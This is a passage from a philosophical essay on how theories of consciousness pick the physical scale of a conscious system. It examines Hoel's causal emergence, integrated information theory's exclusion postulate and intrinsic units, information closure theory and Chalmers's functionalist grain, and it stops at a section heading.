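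Hoel (2025) acknowledges in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that the equal weights have been criticised, citing Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee among others. He had already described the mechanism in *When the map is better than the territory*, where he wrote that choosing a macro model "warps" the distribution of interventions. He related this to channel capacity, which is the most information a noisy channel can carry if the sender picks the best mix of inputs. This connection makes the mathematics much less mysterious, but it also supports the critics, because the micro transition probabilities fix the channel's capacity. In the eight-state example that capacity is exactly 1 bit, so the macro description makes full use of a capacity that the micro system already has.

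Hoel considers the objection that the experimenter imposes the interventions on the system. He replies that nature may impose them too, since a system's surroundings can push it into some states more often than others, in a pattern that matches a macro description. That may well happen, but the same pushes act on the micro states, so the theorem still applies and the macro scale can't have more causal power than the micro scale.

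Hoel's later defence is better. When we test whether a light switch controls a bulb, we compare "up" with "down", without giving more weight to the position that corresponds to more arrangements of atoms. He thinks it would be absurd to require such weighting, since nobody could then study causes at one scale without first working out all the details beneath it.

He is right about how scientists should test switches. But this shows only that "up or down?" is a good question to ask about a switch, and the right weights depend on the question. Showing that the switch has more causal power than its atoms would require a reason to prefer one set of weights regardless of what anyone wants to know. Hoel notes that IIT offers such a reason, based on the system's own "intrinsic perspective", but only if one accepts IIT's postulates.

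### Do other measures agree?

If causal emergence were only an artefact of effective information, it should disappear under other measures of causation. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) tested more than a dozen measures from different fields in *Consilience in Causation* and found that every one could be higher at a macro scale. Effective information was the most conservative of them.

This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one formula, but the measures aren't fully independent. Comolatti and Hoel found that they all combine the same two quantities, sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows it. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would happen without it. If a macro scale can raise these two quantities, we should expect a dozen measures built from them to rise too.

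The eight-state system shows why they rise. If the noisy states are numbered 1 to 7, state 3 leads to state 5 with a probability of only 1/7, while the group leads to the group with certainty, so the macro cause looks far more sufficient. But the two effects are different, and "one of the seven" is much easier to bring about than state 5 in particular. State 3 also leads to the group with certainty, so the macro cause has no advantage when the effect is the same.

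The two scales differ in necessity. Suppose the system starts in state 3 and is in the group one step later. If it had started in another state, it would probably still have ended up in the group, because six of the other seven states also lead there. So the necessity of state 3 for this effect is only 1/7. The necessity of starting in the group is 1, because the eighth state never leads there.

This seems to me the best case for macro causes, and Hoel gives an everyday example. A thermostat reads 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the air molecules were enough to produce that reading, but they weren't necessary, since countless other arrangements would have produced it too. The reading did depend on the temperature. A reductionist can reply that having a certain temperature just is having one of those many arrangements, so a long enough list of micro states would include everything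 that mattered. That may be true, but a reductionist who says this concedes that we have to group the micro states in a particular way to see what the reading depends on.

### Sharing causation between scales

Hoel's rebuilt theory appeared in 2025, and *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) presents the published version. The theory replaces effective information with determinism minus degeneracy, which equals effective information divided by log2(n), where n is the number of states. A score of 1 means that every state reliably leads to a different next state, however many states there are.

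Under the new score, a system can show causal emergence where the original theory found none. For example, a system might have eight states in two groups of four, with each state leading at random to any member of its own group. The effective information is 1 bit at both the fine scale and the scale of the two groups, so there is no gain under the original theory. But the new score divides effective information by the log2 of the number of states, so it rises from 1/log2(8) = 1/3 at the fine scale to 1/log2(2) = 1 for the two groups.

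Hoel argues that the new theory doesn't depend on equal weights, since the score can rise even if both scales use matching interventions. He is correct, but in the eight-state example with one stable state, the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller number. When the experimenter uses the stable state half the time at both scales, both descriptions carry 1 bit, yet the score again rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel also gives a version of the score that adds sufficiency and necessity without this division. It rises in this example too, but mostly because the macro effect is easier to bring about.

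The new score measures how efficiently a description uses its states, rather than how much influence they have. A perfect switch and a perfect dial with 256 settings get the same score, although Hoel had earlier used that pair to show why the number of states should count. It is sensible to want efficiency in a scientific model, but it is less clear why efficiency should count as causal power. Hoel allows researchers to factor the number of states back in if they want to pick out a single scale.

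The rebuilt theory also changes the reply to the exclusion argument. In the original theory, the scale with the most effective information took precedence and could exclude the micro scale altogether, which Hoel now calls counterintuitive. In the new theory, several scales can contribute. Hoel starts at the micro scale and credits each coarser description with whatever it adds to the score. In one eight-state system with a final score of 0.41, the micro scale contributes 0.14, the last step to the coarsest useful description contributes 0.18, and the steps in between contribute the rest.

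That method follows one route from fine to coarse, but there are usually many. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) compare all the groupings and count a description as contributing only if it scores higher than every finer description that can be merged into it. In a system with five states, only five of the 52 possible descriptions contributed. The one that contributed most grouped the states by their role: one state that the system leaves, two that it cycles between and two where it ends up.

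Jansma and Hoel also designed systems in which only one macro scale, out of 877 possible descriptions, made an emergent contribution. In other systems, the contributions were spread widely across scales. This fits how people think about computers, which we can explain in terms of circuits, machine code or an operating system without saying that only one of these is real.

The method still depends partly on a choice about how to divide the credit. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions generally don't add up to the highest possible score, and they suggest that other ways of dividing the credit might work better. A reductionist can also accept all the numbers but interpret them as measures of how useful each grouping is to us.

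### Is predicting everything the same as causing everything?

In *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) make a different objection to the exclusion argument. They think the argument seems convincing because people confuse causation with prediction. Knowing what each neuron will do is enough to predict what the whole brain will do, but it may not be enough to say what caused what.

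Three species of simulated frog illustrate this. The frogs eat small bugs that appear on the left or right, and must jump away from a large predator that looks like a left bug and a right bug joined together.

- **Three-neuron frogs** have one central neuron for left-bugs, one for right-bugs and one for the predator.
- **Two-neuron frogs** have no separate neuron for the predator. It makes the left-bug and right-bug neurons fire together, and the frog jumps away.
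- **Half-frogs** have one central neuron each, for left-bugs or for right-bugs. If one of each kind happens to be sitting side by side in front of a predator, both neurons fire and both half-frogs escape.

Explaining each neuron separately gives the same account of a two-neuron frog and a pair of half-frogs. In both cases, the left side of the predator made one neuron fire and the right side made the other fire. This account predicts the escape perfectly, but it leaves out that the two-neuron frog has evolved a way to detect predators, while the half-frogs escaped by luck.

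Grasso and colleagues find the difference by making a cut, much as one does to calculate φs. When they treat the two neurons of a single frog as independent mechanisms, the calculated probability of escape when both neurons fire is lower than the actual probability. The same cut changes nothing in the half-frogs, whose neurons were already independent. The researchers conclude that the pair of neurons in the two-neuron frog is a cause in its own right.

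This is a good argument against listing causes one neuron at a time, but it is weaker against the exclusion argument. A pair of neurons is still described by giving each neuron's exact state, adding only that the two act together, so it isn't a coarser scale. The first step of the exclusion argument already allows for joint causes, since it refers to all the neurons at once. A reductionist can therefore agree that neurons cause things jointly and still deny that the state of a column causes anything more.

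Grasso and colleagues examined scale in a model of three interacting minicolumns. When they merged two input units into one, the strength of a causal link rose from 0.46 to 0.56 on their measure. The link between one minicolumn and the other two had a strength of 0 over one short time step and 0.28 over two, because signals from the other minicolumns need two steps to pass through the input and output units. Someone who followed the micro units through both steps would also find this dependence.

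### When the micro scale leaves no room

Causal emergence requires some indeterminism or degeneracy at the micro scale. In the swapping pair without errors, each state leads reliably to its own distinct next state, so determinism is already 1 and degeneracy is 0, and merging states can't improve on that. If the finest scale of physics works in the same way, no coarser description can have more causal power on either version of the theory.

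Hoel regards this as an open question about physics. He also argues that a description with no uncertainty might have to cover the entire universe. Nobody could then intervene from outside, so the theory's notion of causation would no longer apply.

Because a brain is not the entire universe, some of the uncertainty in a description of it comes from outside influences that the description leaves out. Including more of them would reduce the noise at the micro scale, and therefore the causal emergence. Causal emergence shares this difficulty with the revised φs.

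### From causal power to consciousness

If a macro scale could have more causal power than the micro scale beneath it, that would answer one objection to the scale claim, that neurons or columns can't be the right units because their molecules do all the causing. But it wouldn't show that any macro scale is conscious. A room's temperature explains what moved the thermostat better than the positions of the room's molecules do, and nobody concludes that the room is conscious. Getting from causal power to experience takes a further premise, such as IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects.

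Effective information is also the wrong kind of causal power for the dependence claim. The switches in the self-copying pair never affect each other, yet the pair has 2 bits of effective information, as many as the swapping pair. The eight-state example has no parts, only a list of states for the whole system, and Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that such a list doesn't determine a system's mechanisms or elements. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires integration has to show that integration, too, can be greater at a macro scale.

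The dispute about weights also matters more for consciousness than elsewhere in science. An engineer who wants to know what the switch does can give "up" and "down" equal weight, and one with a different question can choose other weights. But a person's experience can't depend on which interventions somebody else finds interesting. If the weights instead came from how often that person's brain actually enters each state, the micro scale would always carry at least as much information as the macro scale.

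Jansma and Hoel suggest that human freedom requires the scale of psychology to contribute significantly to what the brain and body do. When causal power is spread over many scales, several could meet this modest requirement at once. If contributing were enough for consciousness, one brain might have an experience at each of those scales. IIT avoids this by allowing only the scale with the most integrated information to be conscious.

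The scale claim doesn't depend on causal emergence, however. Someone might think that consciousness depends on how neurons affect one another without thinking that neurons have more causal power than their molecules. Similarly, whether a king is in check depends on the arrangement of the chess pieces, even if all the causal power on the board belongs to atoms. But someone with this view can't use causal power to explain why neurons are the right scale, so they need another rule for choosing it.

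## How does integrated information theory pick one scale?

IIT uses causal power to choose the scale, but it measures that power with φs, which is high only if the system is integrated. Albantakis and colleagues list brain regions, groups of neurons, single neurons, molecules, atoms and anything finer as possible units, with time steps from minutes down to microseconds. In principle, the analyst calculates φs for every way of dividing the matter into units, states and time steps. According to the theory, the system with the highest score is conscious, and only its units matter to its experience. Every other candidate that overlaps with it is excluded, at any scale.

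### The exclusion postulate

The rule comes from IIT's exclusion axiom, that every experience is definite. Barrett and colleagues explain this to mean that an experience isn't accompanied by other simultaneous experiences with slightly more or less content. For example, a woman who sees a wall and hears a tap drip doesn't have a second experience of only the wall. The exclusion postulate requires the physical basis of an experience to be definite in the same way, consisting of one specific set of units at one specific grain.

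Barrett and colleagues consider this the only one of IIT's axioms that isn't obvious from introspection, but find it a reasonable assumption. If a smaller experience accompanied the woman's own, she would have no way to notice it.

Even if the axiom is true, it doesn't determine which grain wins, since a rule that always chose the finest scale would also give a definite answer. IIT chooses using a principle of maximal existence. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) state that among competing candidates, "the one that actually exists is the one that exists the most". IIT equates physical existence with causal power, and existence as a single thing with φs, so the candidate with the highest φs wins. Marshall and colleagues add that overlapping complexes would count the same unit's causal power more than once. That is a reason to allow only one winner, but it doesn't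 show that the winner should be the candidate with the highest φs. That choice rests on the principle of maximal existence, which a critic can reject without denying that experience is definite.

### From averages to black boxes

If φs were always highest at the finest scale, the rule would make particles, or something smaller, the units of consciousness. In 2016, Hoel and colleagues tested whether integration could be higher at a larger scale, using small networks that loosely resembled groups of neurons. They used an earlier measure, a version of Φ, which the theory then also used to identify the conscious system. Φ could peak at a macro scale if the micro units were noisy, or if several states led to the same next state. These are also the conditions for causal emergence, but this version of Φ is 0 for any system that divides into independent parts. So integration can be greater at a larger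 scale, which effective information couldn't establish.

That study used coarse-graining in a strict sense, where a group's state depends only on the average state of its members. For example, a group of two might be on only when both members are on. A rule that matched the group's state to its second member's would not qualify, because it depends on which member is on.

Averaging makes sense for a group of similar neurons, but not for the inside of one neuron, whose parts do different jobs. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) therefore grouped parts into black boxes. The state of a black box is the state of just one output part at one moment. For a neuron treated as a black box, that part is the axon hillock, the region that sends signals on to other neurons. The synapses and cell body affect the rest of the system only through it. Every part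 of a black box must contribute to its output, and no part can belong to two boxes.

Coarse-graining can raise Φ by averaging, which smooths out noise and degeneracy. Black-boxing can instead raise Φ by revealing integration, because two boxes can share inputs and outputs even if their separate parts don't.

In 2018 Marshall and colleagues also analysed a simple model of the network that controls cell division in fission yeast. They found local peaks, scales at which Φ was higher than at slightly finer or coarser ones, and proposed them as natural levels for scientists to study. According to the 2026 work, a brain may have many such peaks, perhaps at the scales of proteins, synapses, neurons and groups of neurons. It holds that neuroscientists need all of them, but that only the overall maximum determines experience.

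It also corrects a fault in the 2018 method, which tested integration by cutting between micro parts, often inside a black box. If the boxes are the system's units, a cut shouldn't pass through one. But if cuts can only go between boxes, another rule has to prevent the analyst from putting unrelated parts into the same box.

### What can count as a unit?

*Intrinsic units* gives that rule. The units in the title are those of the description the rule picks, and they need not all be the same size. One complex could have both single neurons and groups of neurons as units.

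To define a macro unit, the analyst has to specify four things:

- the micro units that belong to it
- the number of micro time steps in one of its own time steps
- a rule that turns its members' states over those steps into a state of the whole unit
- any outside units that may carry its influence to other units (each outside unit can serve only one macro unit, so that nothing counts twice)

A macro unit must have exactly two states. Marshall and colleagues first argue that the finest units can't have three, because something inside the unit would have to distinguish the third state from the other two, and the unit would then have finer parts. A macro unit does have finer parts, but if it had more than two states, what those parts do would count as causal power at the macro scale, where no cut could affect it.

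The self-copying pair from earlier shows the danger. Its two switches never affect each other, but suppose we could merge them into one unit with four states. Each state would lead to itself, so the unit would score log2(4) = 2 by the original formula. No cut could show that the switches were independent, because cuts go between units and there would be only one. We could make the score as high as we liked by merging more switches into the unit. A single unit with only two states can score no more than 1.

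If minicolumns were the intrinsic units of a brain, each would be either on or off, even though a neuroscientist can describe a minicolumn by several levels of firing.

The limit of two states isn't enough by itself. Suppose A and C form one swapping pair, and B and D form a separate one. Suppose we then merge A with B into a unit that is on only when both are on, and merge C with D in the same way. C and D will both be on next exactly when A and B are both on now, and the same holds in the other direction. The merged units therefore behave exactly like one swapping pair, which has a φs of 2 by the original formula, although nothing connects the two real pairs.

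Marshall and colleagues prevent this by requiring a unit to be "maximally irreducible within". Its members, analysed as a system, must have a φs above 0 and higher than that of any smaller system built from them. Their φs doesn't have to be higher than that of larger systems that contain them, because a unit only has to be part of a conscious system, not conscious itself.

Four units in a square, all off, illustrate the requirement. Each has a 5 per cent chance of coming on if its inputs are off. That chance rises by 5 percentage points if the unit itself is on, and by 60 if its horizontal neighbour is on. The question is whether two vertical neighbours can merge into one unit.

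With no vertical connections, two vertical neighbours have a φs of 0, so they can't merge. Marshall and colleagues add a very weak connection, which raises a unit's chance of coming on by 1 percentage point when its vertical neighbour is on. The pair now has a φs of 0.005, but one unit alone has 0.024, so they still can't merge. When the connection raises the chance by 25 points instead, the pair has a higher φs than either unit alone, and the two can merge.

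This is the camera argument applied to the units themselves. Unconnected photodiodes don't make a conscious system, and unconnected parts don't make a unit.

Once the macro units pass this test, the analyst needs a transition probability matrix for them, which takes four steps:

1. Replace with noise any connections that would let one macro unit influence another through the inside of a third.
2. Calculate the probability of every sequence of micro states during the macro time step.
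3. Average over the possible states of the outside units, given what is known about the system's present state.
4. Add up the sequences that count as each macro state.

To set a macro unit to off, the analyst puts its members into every arrangement that counts as off, equally often. The analyst then calculates φs from the macro table as from any other, without referring to the micro parts again.

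### Three systems in which a larger scale wins

*Intrinsic units* includes three demonstrations, all of which use the original φs formula.

| System | Highest micro φs | What they merged | φs after merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two noisy AND gates | 0.005 | both gates into one unit | 0.788 |
| Four units in two pairs | 0.044 | each pair into one unit | 1.004 |
| Eight units in two mirrored halves | 0.135 | each half into one black box | 1.118 |

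In the first system, each gate has a 95 per cent chance of coming on if both gates were on, and only a 5 or 6 per cent chance otherwise. Both gates are off at the start. Each gate alone has a φs of 0 and the pair has a φs of 0.005, so the pair is eligible to become a unit. The best of the 14 ways to turn the pair's four micro states into two macro states is to treat the merged unit as on only when both gates are on. The merged unit then has a 99.7 per cent chance of staying off if it is off, and about a 90 per cent chance of staying on if it is on.

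In the second system, a unit is likely to turn on only if both members of the other pair were on. Marshall and colleagues merged each pair into a unit that is on when both its members are on. The merged units largely copy each other, like a noisy swapping pair.

The third system uses black-boxing. In each half, two units roughly copy the other half's output, and the half's own output unit tends to come on if either of those two was on. A fourth unit responds to the other three. Marshall and colleagues treated the output unit's state over two micro time steps as the state of the whole half. Again, each half roughly copies the other.

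For the second and third systems, they tried only one promising definition of the merged units' states. This is enough to show that a larger scale can score higher than the smallest one, but not to identify the scale with the highest score.

The first increase, from 0.005 to 0.788, is partly due to the cut. The two gates score about 0.14 before any cut, but only 0.005 of that depends on their being connected. The merged unit keeps its whole score because a single unit can't be cut. Some of the remaining increase comes from the choice of interventions. The analyst turns both gates on in a quarter of the trials at the micro scale and in half of them at the macro scale. Critics of causal emergence object to the same change of weights.

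The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that consciousness needs parts that affect one another. At the winning scale, this system has only one unit, so it has no other units to affect. The only dependence is inside the unit, where a φs of 0.005 was enough. Yet the vertical neighbours in the square also had a φs of 0.005, and they were disqualified because one of them alone scored 0.024.

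Marshall and colleagues could reply that the two gates depend on each other much more than one would expect from a score of 0.005. If A is on, B's state determines whether A has a 95 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of staying on. The score is low only because both gates are off. This is a fair reply, but it means that whether some neurons form a unit can depend on what they are doing at that moment.

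### A new formula can change the winner

*Intrinsic units* appeared in April 2026, but a preprint had been available since 2024. The published demonstrations don't use the October 2025 revision of φs, which requires a system to leave itself alternatives.

Mayner and colleagues applied the revised formula to the two AND gates, varying the chance that a gate comes on when both gates are off. The merged unit scored higher than the two separate gates only when this chance was above 9.6 per cent. At the 5 per cent used in the original demonstration, the separate gates scored higher, which reversed the original result.

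When the merged unit is off, it is 99.7 per cent certain to stay off, so it has almost no alternatives. Its differentiation is −log2(0.997), or about 0.004, and its revised φs can't be higher than that, while the value for the separate gates stays at 0.005.

The second demonstration seems to have the same problem, although Mayner and colleagues don't discuss it. If both merged units are off, the chance that both stay off is about 98.6 per cent, so their revised φs is at most 0.02. Each pair of unmerged units still has a φs of 0.044. The published definition of the merged units' states therefore no longer gives them the higher φs, though another definition might.

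Mayner and colleagues expect that macro systems will often be more differentiated than the micro systems that make them up. In brains, a larger scale may therefore have the most integrated information, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

It is more worrying that two formulas based on the same axioms give different scales for the same pair of gates. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that Φ could be a fundamental physical quantity only if no other formula fitted the axioms equally well. Their example was IIT's choice of distance measure between probability distributions, which the theory had not justified at the time. IIT's proponents now use a measure that they say is the only one that meets a set of requirements. But the 2025 revision changed another part of the formula, and this alone changed which units would be conscious.

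### What the rule predicts

According to Marshall and colleagues, an experience can change only if at least one intrinsic unit changes its state at its own time step. They suggest this step might be about 30 milliseconds if the units are minicolumns. They use this requirement to explain why people see motion in a film but don't experience individual neurons firing. They also use the exclusion of other scales to explain why individual brains are conscious and nations are not.

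The prediction is stricter because each unit can have only two states. Suppose a person's intrinsic units are columns of 100 neurons, and a column is on when at least 50 of its neurons are firing. Her experience should change if the number firing in one column rises from 49 to 50, but not at all if it rises from 60 to 90, even though the second change involves 30 neurons and could have much larger effects on the rest of her brain.

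This bold prediction would be hard to test. If the person reported that something had changed when the number rose from 60 to 90, a defender of IIT could say that the column wasn't the unit, that the threshold was somewhere else, or that the extra firing had switched other units further along. To rule out these replies, researchers would need to know the intrinsic units in advance, and nobody can calculate them for a brain. A series of experiments could still provide evidence against the theory. For example, if people could reliably detect very small changes in the firing of any group of neurons, it would be hard to maintain that the intrinsic units in their brains were large groups with only two states.

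### Does the rule always give an answer?

Two scales might tie for the highest score. In *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, Moon and Pae (2018) imagine a large part of the thalamus and cortex tying with a few neurons in the primary visual cortex, and ask which of the two would be conscious. They were criticizing an earlier version of IIT, but the problem remains under the 2026 definition, which requires a complex to have a higher φs than every system that overlaps with it. Read literally, this means that if two overlapping systems tied for the highest φs, neither would be a complex.

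Exact ties are probably very rare in anything as irregular as a brain, since the scores would have to match to every decimal place. But they are possible. As the error rate of the two AND gates rises, the higher score passes from one scale to the other, and at the crossover the scores are equal. A theory that identifies φs with a fact about consciousness should cover this case.

A more serious difficulty, which already came up for brains, is that φs is undefined for descriptions with memory, in which the future depends on past states as well as the present one. Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. The walk itself has no memory, because the odds for the next number depend only on the present one.

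Now suppose a coarser description records only whether the number is above 10. If the number has just crossed that line, it must be 11, so there is a 50 per cent chance that it will drop back at the next step. If it crossed long ago, it is probably too high to drop back at the next step. The probability of staying above 10 therefore depends on the history, but the transition table allows only one value. That value can't be calculated by treating every number above 10 as equally likely, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many whole numbers.

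Barrett and Mediano argue that one description of this kind is enough to leave the maximum undefined, because the rule compares all possible descriptions. They considered giving equal weight to every possible past and extending those pasts further and further back, but for systems like the random walk the answer may not converge.

The method in *Intrinsic units* suggests a partial reply, though the paper doesn't present it as one. If the finest description is finite and has no memory, then giving equal weight to the micro arrangements within each macro state produces a definite table for every coarser description. Suppose the random walk can't leave the numbers from 1 to 20. Ten of those numbers are above 10. From 11, the walk has a one-half chance of staying above 10, and from the other nine it is certain to stay, so the table would give the chance of staying above 10 as 9.5 ÷ 10, or 95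 per cent.

That figure is well defined but wrong for a walk that has only just crossed the line. The reply also assumes that the world is finite and has no memory at its finest scale. Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields instead.

There may be no highest score, because φs might keep rising as descriptions become finer. Barrett and Mediano say that someone would need to prove that the score has an upper limit. Allowing each unit only two states removes one way for the score to grow, but a finer description can also have more units.

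They suggest that IIT might have to define integrated information from the structure of a system's present state alone, perhaps the state of the brain's electromagnetic field. Such a theory might not need to choose a scale. But it would give up most of the dependence claim, because causal dependence would no longer be part of what consciousness is. Complex mechanisms would still matter, but only because they are needed to produce complex states.

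Even when the maximum exists, there are too many candidates to check them all. A group of two units over one time step has 14 possible definitions of its macro state. A group of four has 65,534, and the same four units over two time steps have about 10^77. The analyst would also have to consider every possible group, and whether a group is eligible depends on the smaller groups inside it.

Building units in stages leaves fewer combinations to check. If four units first form two pairs, only 14 ways remain to combine the pairs over one time step. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that large conscious systems may need such a hierarchy, which is common in living things. They accept that for a real brain their principles can offer only rough guidance about where to look.

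The rule could be correct even though the search it requires is impossible, as Barrett and Mediano acknowledge. One grain of sand on a beach may be the heaviest even if nobody could ever find it. But without that search, IIT's proponents are making an informed guess when they name neurons or minicolumns as the likely units.

### Can the surroundings decide whether a system is conscious?

According to another of IIT's axioms, intrinsicality, an experience exists for itself and not for an outside observer. Mørch argued in 2019 that this conflicts with exclusion. The conflict appears in the earlier three-unit example, where two units formed a complex with a φs of 0.17 and all three together had a φs of 0.13. If new connections to the third unit raised the larger set's φs to 0.20, the pair would no longer be conscious as a separate system, even if its own φs stayed at 0.17 and nothing inside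 it had changed.

Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality means only that an experience doesn't depend on anybody's point of view. External matter can still affect it. Which of two overlapping systems has the higher φs doesn't depend on the observer either, so on this reading the axioms don't contradict each other.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it has the odd result that whether a person is in pain still depends on how she compares with something larger that includes her. In the same way, whether a woman is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there, even though the answer is the same for every observer. Most people would expect pain to depend only on what is happening in the person.

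The same applies to units. A unit has to be more integrated than anything inside it, and among the candidates that meet this condition, the units are those that give the whole complex the highest φs. A neuron could therefore be an intrinsic unit in one brain and only part of a larger unit in another, even if the two neurons were identical and behaved the same way.

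## What other rules for choosing the scale have been proposed?

A person can reject IIT's maximising rule and still think that scale matters. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) describes what any alternative has to explain. When Alice picks up a cup, she is aware of the cup and of her intention to grasp it, but not of the voltage of any neuron controlling her hand. She also doesn't experience what happens at scales larger than herself, such as exchanges within a group of people. Her experience is steady even though single neurons are noisy, and a description of her brain with only two states would be much too coarse to capture it. Chang and colleagues call this the scale problem of consciousness, and they try to solve it by asking at which scales a brain's present state is enough to predict its future.

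### Scales that predict their own future

At a given scale, a system is informationally closed if its present state predicts its next state as well as its present state and its surroundings together would. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits that one variable gives about another. I(A; B | C) is the number it gives to someone who already knows C. If Y is the system and E is its environment, the flow of information from the environment into the system is

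I(next Y; present E | present Y)

The system is closed when this is 0.

A clock in a sealed box is closed simply because it has nothing to do with its surroundings. Chang and colleagues call this trivial closure and don't think it is enough for consciousness. They define non-trivial closure as

I(next Y; present E) − I(next Y; present E | present Y)

The first term is all the information the environment provides about what the system will do next. The second is the part we couldn't have learned from the system's present state. The difference is the information that the system already carries and shares with the environment.

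Suppose the environment is a lamp that is on half the time, and each system below has two states.

| System | Bits the lamp gives about the system's next state | Bits it gives if we already know the system's present state | Non-trivial closure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor that copies a randomly flickering lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sealed clock that switches state at every step, beside the same lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
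| A clock that switches in step with a regularly blinking lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can predict the last clock without looking at the lamp, yet the clock's state also tells us what the lamp is doing.

On this theory, a process is conscious if and only if it is non-trivially closed with respect to its environment and closed with respect to the finest description of everything, including its own parts. The content of the experience is the state of the process, and the level of consciousness is how much non-trivial closure the process has.

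Single neurons tend to fail the second condition, but a group of them may meet it. Suppose a column has 101 neurons. At each step, every neuron has a 60 per cent chance of firing if most of the column has just fired, and a 40 per cent chance if most of it was silent. If one neuron is firing now, the chance that it fires at the next step is only about 52 per cent. Knowing what the rest of the column was doing would improve the forecast, so the neuron isn't closed.

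The majority is much more predictable. If most of the column is firing now, there is about a 98 per cent chance that most of it will fire at the next step. Knowing which neurons are firing doesn't improve the prediction, because nothing in this example depends on that. So the majority is closed, even though every neuron in the column is noisy. Its present state gives about 0.85 bits of information about its next state, compared with about 0.001 bits for a single neuron. To be conscious, the column would also have to carry information about its environment.

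Chang and colleagues think real brains average out noise in similar ways. The gaps between a neuron's spikes are irregular, but its firing rate over a longer interval is more stable, and that rate can signal how strong a stimulus is. Many different firing patterns in a group of neurons can represent the same thing.

The theory's main attraction is that it explains several kinds of unconscious processing in the same way. In a reflex, the stimulus largely determines the response, whatever the circuit was doing before, so the circuit isn't closed. People with blindsight can avoid obstacles they report not seeing. Chang and colleagues suggest that the circuits behind this ability also map stimuli directly to responses. They apply the same idea to skills that become automatic with practice.

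These explanations fit known facts, but nobody had measured closure in the circuits concerned. Chang and colleagues knew of only two studies that had examined the relevant properties, both on salamander retinas. The studies found that large groups of cells carried information about upcoming stimuli and about their own future states. These results show that neurons can have something like closure, but not that closure accompanies consciousness, since few people think a retina has experiences.

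Chang and colleagues also argue that closure should peak at an intermediate scale. At one extreme, the system is the whole universe in full detail, so it has no environment to carry information about. At the other, the description has only one state and carries no information at all. But these extremes differ in how much of the universe the system includes as well as in how finely we describe it. The comparison therefore rules out both extremes as conscious systems, but doesn't show that a column has higher closure than its molecules.

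### Does closure leave out too much and let in too much?

Perfect closure may be too strict a requirement for any real brain to meet. In the example, the column's majority sometimes changes by chance. In a real column, someone who knew every neuron's voltage could probably foresee some of these changes, and the majority would then no longer be closed. If physics is deterministic, someone with full knowledge of the finest scale could predict all of them, so only a process whose future could be predicted perfectly from that process alone could be conscious. We could relax the theory to allow small departures from closure, but it would then need a rule for how small they must be.

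In other ways the theory is too permissive. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that if two independent systems are each non-trivially closed, so is the pair. Suppose one clock is kept in step with a blinking lamp in Oslo, and another with an unrelated lamp in Lima. Each clock has 1 bit of non-trivial closure and the pair has 2. The theory doesn't determine whether there are one, two or three conscious systems here. The dependence claim was supposed to solve this problem, which also arose with the two cameras. Chang and colleagues consider it a significant weakness and suggest adding some form of integration.

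Closure also doesn't require a system to affect its own future. Suppose a light sensor copies a regularly blinking lamp. From the sensor's present state, we can predict what the lamp will do next, and so what the sensor will do next, even though the lamp causes all of the sensor's changes. The sensor is non-trivially closed, just like the clock. If the lamp flickered at random instead, the sensor would lose its closure without any change to its mechanism. Chang and colleagues accept that some purely passive systems could be conscious, but they expect this to be rare because real surroundings can rarely be predicted so well from what a sensor picks up.

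So the theory gives a reason to prefer groups of neurons to single neurons, but it doesn't support the claim that consciousness needs parts that affect one another. It also allows several scales of the same brain to be conscious at once, which IIT rules out. Chang and colleagues suggest that damage might eventually distinguish the two theories. If a densely connected network were cut in half, IIT would predict two conscious halves, whereas under the closure theory the cut might destroy closure and leave neither half conscious. They describe this prediction as premature.

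### The scale at which a brain has the organisation of a mind

Functionalists hold that the right scale is the one at which a brain has the organisation that makes it a mind. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers proposed that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation at a grain fine enough to determine how they are disposed to behave. He thought the level of neurons would probably be fine enough for a brain, though a coarser level might also work.

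Chalmers's argument uses gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace Alice's neurons one at a time with electronic devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons would. She behaves as before at every stage and still says that she sees a bright red apple. If the devices couldn't support experience, her experience might fade gradually, so that she was badly wrong about what she saw while reasoning as well as ever. Or it might vanish suddenly when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. Chalmers finds both outcomes very implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same.

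The argument makes it plausible that the material of the neurons doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that neurons are the right scale. Surgeons could replace a whole column with one device that exchanged the same signals with its neighbours, and Alice would still say the same things. They could then replace larger and larger pieces, until one device had replaced her entire brain. A defender can reply that a sudden change in her consciousness would be less surprising if surgeons replaced half her brain in one step. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how small the pieces must be.

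Kanai and Ma consider a rule that chooses the scale by behaviour alone. It treats two inner states as the same if they would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. This gives the coarsest description that still determines behaviour. But the rule can't distinguish a brain from a lookup table that behaves the same way, so Kanai and Ma, who had defended it earlier, now regard it as incomplete.

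Kanai and Ma use two switches to illustrate what a description of inputs and outputs leaves out. The first switch copies the second, and the second comes on if either the first switch or an outside input was on, but not both. The output is the state of the first switch. A table listing the correct output for every history of inputs would behave just like the pair. But flipping the second switch by hand may change what the pair does afterwards, while the table need not contain anything that corresponds to that switch. Kanai and Ma therefore count a system's internal mechanisms as part of its organisation.

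### How much of the inside counts?

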